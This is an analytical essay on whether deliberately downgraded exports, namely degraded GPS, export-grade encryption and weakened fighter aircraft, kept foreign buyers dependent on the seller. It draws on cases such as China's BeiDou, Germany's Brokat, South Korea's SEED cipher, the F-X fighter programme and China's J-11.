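China's programme began well before the American arguments of 1995. According to *Navigation system's historical timeline* (Zhao, 2020), scientists led by Chen Fangyun proposed a two-satellite positioning system in 1983 and tested the idea with two existing satellites in 1989. The government approved the project, called BeiDou, in February 1994 to ease China's heavy reliance on foreign networks. The first satellite was launched in October 2000, five months after the United States stopped degrading GPS.

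Chinese officials were divided during those 17 years. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) describes how senior scientists and military officers argued for an independent system while other leaders saw no need to pay for a replacement for GPS, which was free. This is good evidence that a useful import can delay a substitute, and it comes from the 1990s, when the GPS signal was still degraded. It is harder to say how much of the delay GPS caused, because China was also short of money and its leaders gave priority to human spaceflight. Pollpeter and colleagues rate funding as the most influential factor in the programme's early years.

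The best-known explanation for BeiDou is a retired senior Chinese officer's account of the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. Chan reported it in 2009 in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, without naming him. He said the Chinese military fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan as a warning. The first hit its target, but the military lost track of the other two. According to him, Chinese officers concluded that a disruption to GPS was responsible, and so decided to build their own system.

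The story does not explain BeiDou's origin, because the government had approved the project two years earlier. The South China Morning Post has given a different origin, the *Yinhe* incident of 1993, in which the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship of carrying materials for chemical weapons. The technical claim is also uncertain. Selective Availability affected the whole world at once, so the military could not have used it to degrade GPS only around Taiwan. Local jamming or a fault in the missiles' own equipment could also explain the loss. The story may still matter, because officers who believed it would have argued harder for a larger system. *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) describes the episode as having "further fueled" an existing effort.

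The first version of BeiDou entered service in 2003. It had two main satellites, covered only the region around China and was accurate to about 20 metres. Pollpeter and colleagues report that GPS still had 95% of China's satellite navigation receiver market in 2010, and that BeiDou had only 120,000 users in 2012, although the system could serve 800,000. The cheapest Chinese receiver cost several times as much as a comparable GPS unit. Some users, such as fishing fleets, chose BeiDou because they did not need much accuracy or because it could send short text messages.

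By 2010, the Chinese state had spent 16 years working on a replacement for GPS, so GPS's high market share in China was poor evidence that the free signal had kept the country dependent. Chinese companies and consumers had no reason to pay for an alternative, so the government funded one on military grounds. Wilson reports that the Chinese military had considered its reliance on a foreign system a strategic weakness since at least the mid-1980s.

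In 2013 the Chinese government published the technical details that manufacturers needed to build BeiDou receivers, and Samsung and the American chipmaker Qualcomm began supporting the signal in phones that year. The government also gave domestic companies tax breaks, subsidies and preference in public purchasing. BeiDou's share of the Chinese market had reached nearly 20% by about 2015.

### Russia and India

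Russia's GLONASS offered a free civilian signal that its operators did not degrade. In the mid-1990s it was about as accurate as GPS would have been without Selective Availability. Yet Pace and colleagues found that GLONASS receivers were rare outside Russia, which suggests that accuracy was not the main reason customers chose a system. Many competing companies sold cheap GPS receivers, while the future of GLONASS looked doubtful because of the strain on Russia's military budget. GLONASS reached global coverage in 1996, fell into disrepair and recovered only in 2011.

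The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellites in 1982 for its own armed forces, not in response to degraded GPS. GLONASS still weakened the case for degrading GPS, because an enemy could use the Russian signal instead. The National Research Council's committee gave this as one of its reasons for ending the policy.

India has built a smaller system that covers its own region. The *Times of India* has traced the project to the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, during the last year of Selective Availability. The system supplements global services rather than replacing them, and it gives India some protection against losing GPS for much less than a worldwide system would cost. Japan, an American ally that never had much reason to fear being cut off, also has a regional system that works alongside GPS.

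### Degradation and the fear of a cut-off

These histories make more sense if one separates the worry that the GPS signal was not accurate enough from the worry that the United States might withdraw it. Only the second problem required a country to have its own satellites.

A country that was unhappy with 100-metre accuracy could buy or build a correction service. Pace and colleagues quote an estimate of $85 million for 15 small satellites that would supplement GPS across the world, about a ninth of the lowest estimate for a full replacement. Corrections are useless without the GPS signal, so a government that paid for differential stations was investing in GPS, and Selective Availability may even have encouraged such investment. Europe and Japan were both planning their own satellite correction services in 1995.

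The dates also suggest that degradation was not the main cause. China launched every BeiDou satellite after degradation had ended. Wilson gives reported spending of $2.57 billion from 1994 to 2012 and planned spending of $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion from 2013 to 2020, so roughly three-quarters of the total was planned for after the United States had decided to buy satellites without the feature. Similarly, the European Commission had spent only about €82 million of Galileo's estimated €4 billion cost by December 2001, and the first satellite was launched in 2005.

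Degradation may still have helped both projects to start, since China approved BeiDou in 1994 and Europe began Galileo in 1999, before the United States stopped degrading the signal in 2000. It reminded every user that the American military could change the signal, which would have made a cut-off seem more likely. The National Research Council's committee found that many telecommunications companies hesitated to use GPS because they worried about its reliability and Selective Availability, although it already met their timing needs. The surviving evidence does not show how much weight Chinese and European officials gave this reminder. If it had been decisive, the programmes should have lost support after 2000, but both grew.

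The fear of a cut-off had better grounds. *US to Shut Down GPS in Crisis* (December 2004) described a new presidential policy that reportedly led to orders to plan for shutting down civilian GPS in certain emergencies. The writer recalled that Washington had previously told Europeans they did not need Galileo because the US would never turn GPS off.

Ending the degradation also gave rivals a new reason to build their own systems, although the National Research Council's committee had hoped it would discourage them. Better accuracy made car navigation, and later phone maps, practical for ordinary customers, which increased the value of the market rivals might enter. Wilson says that China began its large effort to create a navigation industry only after 2000, when the commercial potential had become clear.

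### What dependence remains

China's BeiDou system reached global coverage in 2020. Sewall and colleagues count 45 working BeiDou satellites, against 31 for GPS, and report that its satellites are visible more often than American ones in 130 of 195 countries. China has built about 120 monitoring stations abroad, while the United States has 11. Chinese companies sell railways, ports and other infrastructure that use the BeiDou signal. One Chinese estimate puts BeiDou's users at more than a billion, though many may not know they use it.

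GPS kept its users. Most receivers now take signals from several systems at once, and every such device on the market in 2015 included GPS. American companies could add BeiDou to their chips at little extra cost. A phone owner in China probably still uses GPS every day but would hardly notice if it disappeared, because the phone would use the other signals. In the leverage model, the value users would lose without GPS fell close to zero.

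The United States may now have more to lose than its rivals from turning off civilian GPS. Sewall and colleagues cite an official estimate that an outage could cost the American economy up to $1 billion a day. In July 2024, Weeden reports, a federal advisory board warned that Galileo and BeiDou were offering more advanced services than GPS, with better protection against jamming and false signals.

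BeiDou has also given other countries an alternative to GPS. In March 2026 Al Jazeera reported rumours that Iran was using it to target Israeli and American military assets. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (2026) quotes the navigation expert Todd Humphreys, who would not be surprised if Iranian drones and missiles used BeiDou but thought it less likely that Iran had access to the military codes.

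## Did export-grade encryption keep foreign buyers on American software?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, much of the world used web browsers and office programs from American companies such as Netscape and Microsoft. The US government allowed only weak encryption in most of the copies these companies sent abroad, which became known as "export-grade" versions. A foreign customer got the same browser as an American one, but with encryption that a determined outsider could break.

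Export-grade encryption was much easier to replace than GPS, which a country could replace only with its own satellites. Researchers had already published the mathematics of encryption, so a company that wanted something better needed only a few good programmers. Foreign substitutes appeared within a few years, but most of the buyers who adopted them replaced only the encryption and kept the American browser.

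### What the number of bits means

An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and someone who does not have it can try every possible string in turn. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. The 128-bit keys that banks wanted have about 5 × 10²¹ times as many possible values as a 56-bit key.

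The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes two cases in which 40-bit keys were broken. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, recovered a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but at the same speed it would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

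### The rules from 1992 to 2000

American law had long treated encryption as a munition, and the State Department decided most exports case by case. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, to ease export rules for mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical reason for the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise.

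The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. "Key recovery" in the second row means a third party keeps a spare key so the authorities can read a message without its sender's help.

| Date | What American companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | Government review of the product |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products | A promise to develop key recovery within two years |
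| May 1997 | Any key length, for banking transactions | One review of the product |
| 1998 | 56-bit products | One review, with no promise about key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any key length, to private customers | One review, and no sales to seven countries accused of supporting terrorism |

From 1992 to 1998 the basic limit on key length rose by 16 bits. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become 16 times faster in six years, so four more bits would have kept export-grade messages as hard to read as before. The government raised the limit by much more than faster computers required, so industry pressure is a better explanation for the increase.

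The rules also made exceptions for favoured buyers. Before 1996 a bank could usually get a licence to use strong encryption internally and with other banks. This did not help with internet banking, because customers logged in from home with ordinary browsers.

### Readable traffic and a leading industry

The National Research Council's committee, which interviewed senior officials, identified two purposes behind the controls. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of this ability whatever they did, so a delay of several years would have counted as a success. The second purpose was to watch and influence what companies developed. Companies seeking an export licence had to show the government in detail how their products worked.

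Officials also told the committee that they wanted the American information technology industry to stay strong. That strength also mattered for reading foreign messages, because exports with weakened encryption could keep those messages readable only while foreigners kept buying American software. Supporters of the controls relied on American dominance of the software market when they argued that the policy worked. A customer who left for a foreign supplier therefore set back both aims.

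By 2000 the government had changed its view of how to keep the industry ahead. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Tully (2000) that civilian and military officials had realised companies would stay world leaders if they could export with few restrictions and spend the profits on research. Nvidia's Huang now makes much the same argument about chips.

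The policy was never likely to do much against the most important targets. The committee noted that major powers tended to use their own encryption, which limits on American exports could not affect. Weak software mattered more for ordinary companies, smaller governments and individuals, many of them in countries allied to the United States.

### What the studies of the market found

The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, published a joint study of the market in January 1996. They found that American companies still dominated world software sales and that no foreign manufacturer offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. They also found that customers could not measure a product's strength, so some chose foreign products labelled as stronger. Both agencies helped run the controls, and far fewer companies answered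 their questions than expected. But the National Research Council's committee, which criticised the controls, agreed that American companies were dominant.

That committee, led by the former deputy secretary of state Kenneth Dam, published its report later in 1996. It accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not yet filled the gap that the controls left. But Americans, who could buy encryption of any strength, seldom used it either. The committee concluded that export controls and a lack of interest had probably both slowed its spread abroad. The committee's comparison with the American market is the closest thing to a counterfactual here, and it suggests that American companies kept their early market share in large part because customers did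 not care about encryption.

The National Research Council committee still recommended loosening the controls in stages. It observed that officials judged foreign competition by the products already on sale, while companies worried about the products that would come next. Switching costs are high for business software, so the first adequate product often keeps the customer. Developing software also takes little capital, and a single country with lax rules could produce a serious competitor. The committee did not favour ending the controls at once, partly because intelligence would be lost. It also pointed out that ending them would not guarantee sales abroad, because other governments might respond by restricting imports.

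The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its estimates ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products whose sole purpose was security, to many tens of billions, counting every product that might include some encryption.

The best-known evidence of foreign competition is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used keys much longer than 56 bits. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany, whose total had risen from 76 to 104.

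The team, led from George Washington University, found the 149 additional products in three weeks by searching the web and posting requests on mailing lists. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group opposed to the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for an American security company with an interest in the result. The count treats a program with ten users the same as one with a million. The team did not recount American products, which had numbered 963 in 1997, so there is no up-to-date American figure for comparison. The internet was growing quickly in those years, and foreign companies would have written more encryption software under any export policy.

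A strong algorithm does not guarantee a secure product. When the National Research Council's committee read brochures for products in an earlier version of the survey, it found many with serious design faults, including a British program that accepted a one-character password. At the time, the surveyors had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the listed products. Hoffman and colleagues later judged that foreign and American products were of similar quality on average, with good and bad ones in both groups.

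The survey is better evidence that substitutes were available than that customers were buying them. It also shows how foreign sellers used the American rules to promote their own products. JCP, a British company, described export versions as "crippled", and Cybernetica, an Estonian one, promised strong encryption with no back doors. An American advisory committee reported in 1998 that foreign customers' own governments and local companies often told them that all American encryption had a back door. The American government's campaign for key recovery had made this easy to believe. In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned that American exports were too weak to rely on, and another Indian body replied that it might require financial institutions to buy Indian security software.

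### Brokat's way into the banks

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold a substitute for export-grade encryption. Its founders had planned to sell modular software to banks and paid for the first two years with consulting work. The American rules then gave them a much better opening. Their Xpresso package sent the customer's browser a small program that raised the connection's encryption from 40 bits to 128.

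*U.S. Restrictions on Exports Aid German Software Maker*, by Andrews in *The New York Times* in April 1997, described the result. Brokat had more than 30 large financial customers, and its staff had grown from 30 to 110 in a year. One customer was Bank 24, Deutsche Bank's online subsidiary, whose 110,000 internet customers used Netscape's or Microsoft's browser. Netscape's Peter Harter complained that he could sell his product to Citibank but not to Deutsche Bank.

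By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half of Europe's internet banking market, according to the same American advisory committee. The committee wanted the controls relaxed and didn't explain how it arrived at the market share, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Independent evidence supports the general picture, as a research company ranked Brokat first in the world for software installed on banking and other transaction websites, according to American Banker's *Internet Software Firm From Germany Tackles United States Market*. Brokat counted 1,600 financial institutions as customers, though they shared about 100 installations, according to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce Software Firm Takes Wholesale Path into US*.

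Encryption made up 10% or less of Brokat's revenue by 1998. The company had used it to win banks as customers, then sold them larger systems that connected their old computers to the internet. The American restriction on banking software had ended by then. In September 1997 Microsoft announced that banks around the world could use its 128-bit system, which worked with both its own browser and Netscape's (Microsoft 1997). Brokat had lost its original advantage, but its revenue in the third quarter of its 1998–99 financial year was 125% higher than a year before. Banks that had built their online services on its software had little reason to replace it.

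Washington had therefore lost a market much larger than the one it restricted. The loss was not permanent. Brokat spent heavily on acquisitions, borrowed €125 million in 2000 and went bankrupt in November 2001, after technology shares collapsed. It is hard to know how far Brokat would have got without the export rules. It would probably have sold banking software in Germany anyway, since that was the founders' first plan, but it would have had to compete with Netscape and Microsoft from the start.

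Brokat also shows the limits of the substitution. Its customers kept their American browsers and replaced only the weakened encryption, using a small add-on that worked inside them. This deprived Washington of traffic it had hoped to read. If stronger encryption had required a new browser, many more foreign buyers would probably have put up with the weak version.

### How South Korea replaced the cipher and became tied to Microsoft

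In 1998 a South Korean government agency developed SEED, a national cipher with a 128-bit key. According to Kim, in *Korea Paying Price for Microsoft Monoculture*, policymakers considered 40-bit encryption too weak for online payments, and ordinary browsers did not yet offer 128-bit encryption. Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, call the whole system a by-product of the American restrictions. It was a clear case of a state replacing foreign technology with its own, and technically it worked. By the end of 2000, 20 banks were offering internet banking through the government's system.

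No standard browser could use SEED, so customers had to install a plug-in, a small program that adds a function to a browser. At first there were plug-ins for both Netscape and Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Then Netscape lost the browser market, and the only remaining plug-in used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. Banks and shops had no commercial reason to support anything else. By 2009 about 99% of South Korean computers ran Windows, and a similar share of internet users used Internet Explorer. People with other browsers could not bank or shop online.

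South Korea had replaced an American cipher but become more dependent on an American company, Microsoft. In 2009, almost 60% of South Korean users still had the 2001 version of Internet Explorer, compared with less than 25% worldwide, because companies did not want to rewrite and test pages that relied on ActiveX. Microsoft wanted to phase out ActiveX over security concerns, and each new version of Windows or Internet Explorer risked breaking the banks' websites.

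Kim and colleagues surveyed 401 volunteers, 80 of whom had used both South Korean and foreign internet banking. Of those 80, 70% preferred the foreign services, mostly because they were simpler or followed common web standards. The group was small, and volunteers interested in the subject may have been unusually critical. The researchers' technical objections are more convincing. South Koreans could not benefit from security improvements in other browsers, and few outsiders could check a closed system for mistakes. Criminals could also exploit users' habit of installing programs on request.

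American export rules explain South Korea's development of SEED well, but its reliance on ActiveX less well. Foreign banks could get 128-bit encryption from Microsoft from 1997, the year before SEED. But the United States did not extend similar treatment to online merchants until 1998, and the rules had changed so often that the South Korean government had reason to want its own cipher. Browsers could not produce the digital signatures that South Korean law promoted for online transactions, so banks might have needed a plug-in even with a strong American cipher.

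US export controls do not explain why the South Korean system lasted so long. The United States freed strong encryption for export in January 2000, within about two years of SEED's creation, but the system lasted another two decades. Security companies had added ActiveX programs for other purposes, such as protecting the keyboard from spyware, until nobody knew where to begin removing them. The government withdrew the ActiveX requirement after Kim and colleagues first published their criticism in 2010. About two years later, Anderson wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *I'm from the Government and I'm here to help* that officials had still not approved any alternative.

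Lost sales then added pressure for change. In 2014 foreign fans of a South Korean television drama tried to buy a coat worn by its heroine, but gave up because of ActiveX and the official certificates. Regulators then stopped requiring the certificates for online shopping, according to Asia Economy. Yoon (2017) reported that the government planned to remove ActiveX from all public websites by 2020. Parliament ended the certificates' special legal status in May 2020, 21 years after their introduction, according to The Korea Times' *New digital certificates* (2020).

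Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, surveyed 400 people and found that 97% of those who used banking services had installed the security software that came with them. The computers of 48 users had an average of nine such programs each, many of them out of date. A seller that weakens a product for a few years can push a buyer into a substitute that lasts much longer, which may suit neither country.

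### The weakness that stayed at home

The controls did not limit encryption inside the United States, but they weakened what Americans used. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in shops and an export-grade version for download, since foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped one release of Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, with 40-bit encryption to customers everywhere. Americans could replace it with stronger encryption, but the National Research Council's committee expected that many would not bother.

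Writing two versions of a program cost companies little, but marketing and supporting both was expensive. Because about half of their sales were abroad, many sold a single product that the government would let them export. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed sales of encryption in the United States. IBM made money from its slow printer because it could keep it separate from the fast one, but American software companies often could not separate their domestic and foreign customers, so both got the weak version.

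The damage also outlasted the rules. Many of the export-grade options built into widely used software stayed there after 2000 because removing them might have stopped older programs from connecting. In 2015 and 2016 researchers announced three security flaws, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that let attackers exploit these options. The flaws put users of modern software at risk even though they had never chosen weak encryption.

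Scans by University of Michigan researchers in March 2015 found that about 37% of websites with browser-trusted certificates were open to FREAK, including the National Security Agency's public website. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were open to Logjam. A 2016 paper by Aviram and colleagues found that 33% of all servers offering encrypted web pages were open to DROWN. These percentages cannot be added together, because the groups overlap and the researchers counted different things. They also measure exposure, not attacks. The export rules were not the only cause, because DROWN also depended on servers that still supported an obsolete protocol, and FREAK on mistakes in browsers.

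The United States was able to end Selective Availability overnight because it controlled every GPS satellite. Nobody had that kind of control over export-grade encryption, which companies had copied into millions of other people's machines. Fifteen years after Washington stopped requiring the weak versions, administrators in the United States and elsewhere still had to find them and switch them off on each server.

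## Do downgraded weapons keep their buyers tied to the seller?

Downgraded weapons often create lasting dependence, but mostly because buyers need the maker's parts and support, which owners of full-strength weapons need just as much. An air force needs parts for as long as a fighter flies, often 30 years or more. It also has no simple fix for a weak fighter, whereas foreign banks could fix the weak encryption in an American browser with a small add-on.

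### Weakening the weapon and supplying its parts

Exporters can fit an older radar, use simpler armour or leave out the best missiles and shells. They can also withhold the software that controls the radar and weapons, so the buyer cannot add missiles from another country. If the buyer will build the weapon at home, the seller can hold back manufacturing knowledge. The Pentagon did this when South Korea planned to build American fighters under licence, according to the US government's auditors in *U.S.-Korea Fighter Coproduction Program* (GAO, 1990).

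Sellers usually downgrade weapons to limit the danger if the buyer becomes an enemy. In his memoir, Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works design office, described an export fighter "designed to be vulnerable to our own state-of-the-art interceptors", a passage quoted in Hush-Kit's *The story of the F-20 Tigershark (including pilot interview)* (2023).

The seller's leverage comes from what the buyer needs after delivery. Engines wear out, missiles expire and an army at war can use up its ammunition in weeks. Colonel John Blose, in *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X* (1984), explained that the United States designed its support procedures to influence how buyers could use their weapons, since it was often the only source of spare parts, training and ammunition. US sales agreements also limited the weapons to legitimate self-defence.

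### Soviet "monkey models"

Soviet officers reportedly called their weakest export versions "monkey models". Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to Britain, popularized the name in the West in the 1980s. He may have exaggerated how crude these weapons were, but they did differ from the Soviet versions. The MiG-23MS, which Moscow sold to Arab countries in the 1970s, had the small radar of the older MiG-21 and could not fire the longer-range missiles that Soviet MiG-23s carried. The T-72M export tank had a turret of plain cast steel, while newer Soviet T-72s had a layer of another material inside the steel to help stop shells.

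Egypt, Iraq and Syria all bought downgraded Soviet weapons, and their relations with Moscow turned out very differently.

Egypt broke with its Soviet supplier, but its main complaints were about how much equipment Moscow sent and how quickly. President Anwar Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972. After the 1973 war with Israel, Moscow withheld spare parts and pressed India, which built MiG-21s under licence, to refuse them too. Egypt could not make its own aircraft because it had abandoned a fighter project in 1969. In 1976 Sadat ended the friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, and China sent him engines for his MiGs. By the 1980s Egypt was flying American F-16s, and Moscow had lost one of its most important customers despite making full use of its control over spare parts.

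Iraq bought weapons from more than one country. The Soviet Union suspended deliveries when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, but later resumed them and remained the largest supplier. France was probably the second largest, and generally sold Iraq more advanced equipment than the Soviet Union did, including Mirage F1 fighters.

Syria flew the same MiG-23MS as Egypt and lost more than 80 aircraft to Israel over Lebanon in 1982. It had more reason than most buyers to blame its equipment, but it stayed with Moscow, which the losses persuaded to send long-range air-defence missiles and better MiGs. The United States was arming Israel, so Syria had few other suppliers to turn to. These three histories suggest that access to other suppliers affected whether buyers stayed much more than the downgrading did.

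### The American fighter that nobody wanted

The United States had sold a weaker export fighter very successfully before the policy that failed. Northrop's F-5 was simple, cheap and less capable than the US Air Force's main fighters, but 32 countries bought more than 2,600 of them, according to *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987). *Northrop's F-20 Tigershark* (Bessette, 1986), a study by a US intelligence official, gives several reasons: Washington gave about 900 F-5s away as military aid, many of the recipients had never owned a jet fighter, and there was little foreign competition. No official document described the F-5 as second-rate.

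In May 1977 President Carter, who wanted to restrain the arms trade, banned the development of advanced weapons solely for export. In January 1980 he made an exception for an "intermediate" fighter, the F-X, with a cost and performance between those of the F-5E and the new F-16. It was to have limited range and somewhat restricted ability to attack ground targets, and was meant to be hard for buyers to upgrade without American approval. Manufacturers had to develop it at their own expense.

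General Dynamics, which made the F-16, offered a version called the F-16/79 with an older engine that produced 18,000 pounds of thrust instead of the standard 25,000. The company spent only about $50 million on it, by Bessette's account. Northrop redesigned the F-5 around a single modern engine and eventually called the result the F-20. Northrop improved the aircraft until it was close to the F-16 in many respects, and had spent about $1.2 billion when it gave up in December 1986.

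Neither the F-16/79 nor the F-20 entered service with any air force. In August 1982 the Pentagon sent a team to Peru to offer 26 F-16/79s, but Blose reports that the head of the Peruvian air force cancelled his appointment when he learned that the full F-16 was not on offer. *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986) reports that Venezuela tested the F-16/79 in flight and then asked for the F-16. Jordan worried that accepting the F-20 would hurt its chances of getting the F-16 later.

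President Reagan kept the F-X policy but undermined it by approving the F-16 for Pakistan and Venezuela in 1981. Each approval made the next refusal harder to defend. Singapore had ordered a small batch of F-16/79s, but when Washington approved the F-16 for Thailand, Singapore insisted on the F-16 too and got it. Officials also offered to let some small Gulf states buy an advanced fighter once they had learned to operate the F-X, but none of them bought the F-X. At a congressional hearing in March 1984, an American official reported that countries had bought more than 1,100 fighters of other types since the policy began and no F-X aircraft. Richard Armitage, a Pentagon official, told the same hearing, "We cannot force these countries to buy the F-X."

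Officials thought the main reason was that the US Air Force did not fly either aircraft. Buyers could not be sure that parts and improvements would keep coming for a fighter the Americans did not use. The official label of "intermediate" also made the purchase look humiliating. Australian Aviation wrote at the time that any country buying the F-16/79 would have to ask why it had to settle for a "detuned" F-16. France was also selling Mirages, sometimes on easier credit.

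Unlike the home users who bought IBM's slow printer, air forces cared about what the weaker version lacked. The F-X had somewhat less speed, range and prestige, and a discount of about a sixth was too small to make up for that. In 1985 Northrop offered the US Air Force the F-20 at $15 million each, when the latest F-16 cost $18 million.

The policy was not tested fairly, because it depended on Washington keeping the F-16 off the market, and that restraint did not last. Martin and Schmidt think the F-20 would have been more likely to find some buyers if it had. Two of the three F-20s also crashed during demonstration flying, although investigators found no fault in the aircraft. But longer restraint would probably have sent some customers to France, since few of them could build their own fighter.

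The failure of the F-X hurt Northrop badly but did little harm to the United States. Most of the countries that refused the weaker aircraft wanted the F-16, and those that got it needed American parts and upgrades for decades. Washington therefore gained more leverage over them than a successful F-X would have given it, but had to accept the spread of a more dangerous weapon.

### Taiwan built its own fighter, then bought the F-16

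Northrop had counted on Taiwan more than any other customer. Taiwan had been assembling F-5s under licence since 1974 and needed a successor. The United States refused it the F-4 in 1978, the improved F-5 later that year, and any fighter more advanced than the F-5E in January 1982, mainly to protect its new relationship with Beijing.

Taiwan then built its own fighter, which most F-X customers could not do. In an April 1985 memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Taiwan* (2025) files, David Laux of the National Security Council staff wrote that the programme gained momentum after the 1982 refusal because Taiwan decided it could not count on buying advanced aircraft from anyone. State Department talking points in another folder at the library date the programme's start to 1978. The 1982 refusal therefore sped up the programme but did not start it, though earlier refusals may have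 helped to do so.

American officials wanted Taiwan to succeed in building its own fighter. Washington had promised Beijing in August 1982 that it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, and a fighter built in Taiwan did not count as an American sale. Laux wrote that encouraging Taiwan to make its own equipment would "ease our own problem" of keeping the promise. A review released by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2025) shows that the US Air Force also strongly supported the plan, provided that American companies helped through licensed agreements. General Dynamics helped with the airframe, Garrett with the engines and Lear Siegler with the electronics.

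Washington also limited this help. The State Department let one American company analyse and criticise the design but not take an active part in developing it. Officials assured Beijing that the engines were too weak for the aircraft to do much beyond air defence.

The result was the Ching-kuo, which first flew in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ching-kuo Indigenous Defense Fighter* calls its weak engines a fatal flaw but judges it technically superior to any aircraft that China had built by then. The Ching-kuo's radar evolved from the one General Electric had developed for Northrop's F-20, a fighter Taiwan had failed to buy.

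In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan (USC US-China Institute's *Bush Announces Sale of F-16 Aircraft to Taiwan, 1992*). FAS reports that the decision was based on an understanding that Taiwan could already produce advanced fighters. If so, Taiwan's own fighter, the Ching-kuo, helped to end the US refusal to sell such aircraft, which had hastened its development. Other reasons for the sale were that China was receiving its first modern Russian fighters that year and Bush was campaigning for re-election. Speaking at the F-16 factory in Texas, he warned that some proposed defence cuts would "needlessly throw defense workers out of work", according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*.

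Taiwan also ordered 60 Mirage 2000s from France and cut its order for the Ching-kuo from 250 to 130. Australian Aviation reported that the cut had probably put any significant further development of the Ching-kuo in doubt. FAS confirms that Taiwan dropped its plan for a more powerful engine because the imports were arriving. This is some of the clearest evidence in this history that a good import can stop the development of a substitute. The import was the real F-16, although an older model.

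Taiwan then became dependent again. It asked for newer F-16s in 2006, but the Obama administration did not accept the request and offered to upgrade the old ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*. Taiwan signed for 66 new aircraft only in 2020, the first such American sale since 1992, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. It had no production line of its own during those 14 years, though its engineers later developed the Ching-kuo into a trainer, which flew in 2020.

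### Russia sold China the Su-27

China was in a weaker position than Taiwan in the early 1990s. The United States and Europe had stopped selling it weapons after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, and its own fighters were a generation behind. Russia needed money to keep its aircraft factories open, and from 1992 it delivered the Su-27SK to China. This was an export version of one of Russia's best fighters, and its electronics were less advanced than those in Russia's own later models.

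In 1996 Russia also sold China a licence to assemble 200 Su-27SKs, which China called the J-11. The factory in Shenyang assembled them from Russian kits, and Russia continued to supply the engines and radars. This should have kept China dependent, because every J-11 needed Russian parts to be built and to stay in service.

China stopped ordering Russian fighter kits in the mid-2000s, after about 100 aircraft. The usual explanation is that the design was ageing and could not carry Chinese missiles, because the radar and weapons software were Russian. Shenyang then produced the J-11B, which looked much the same but had a Chinese radar, Chinese missiles and eventually Chinese engines. Russian officials complained that China had copied the aircraft, and in 2008 the two governments signed an agreement to protect intellectual property in arms deals.

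Withholding the software gave China a reason to replace the electronics. But China had been developing another modern fighter, the J-10, since the 1980s, so it already wanted to design its own before the Su-27 deal. The licence probably did more than the weakening to help China replace Russian technology. Under it, Shenyang's workers learned to assemble a large modern fighter, and its engineers got a proven airframe whose Russian contents they could replace piece by piece. If Russia had sold only finished aircraft, China would have learned less, though it would also have had fewer fighters in the meantime.

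Russia still earned billions of dollars from the sales when its industry badly needed the money. China also bought about 100 Su-30s, a more capable attack version, and, in 2015, 24 of the even better Su-35. Unlike Taiwan, it did not cut its own programmes when better imports arrived. Its arms imports in 2020–24 were 64% lower than in the previous five years, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The engines took China the longest to replace.

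### When the seller stops the parts

Iran's F-14 fleet is the best-known test of how long an air force can manage without its supplier. Under the Shah, Iran received 79 F-14s, then the US Navy's most advanced fighters, with no important downgrades. After the 1979 revolution, Washington cut off parts and withdrew the American technicians. Engineers who knew the aircraft expected the fleet to stop flying fairly soon.

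Iran used the F-14 throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988 and was still flying some in the 2020s. Its mechanics took parts from grounded aircraft, learned to make others and bought more through smugglers. In 2008, two years after the US Navy retired its own F-14s, Congress barred the Pentagon from selling surplus parts for them, for fear that they would reach Iran. The US cut-off still did a lot of damage, since only part of the fleet could fly at any time and Iran could not buy a comparable replacement.

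Iran's need for parts did give Washington something to trade. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran missiles and spare parts for air-defence batteries, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Three hostages were released, but kidnappers in Beirut seized three more Americans.

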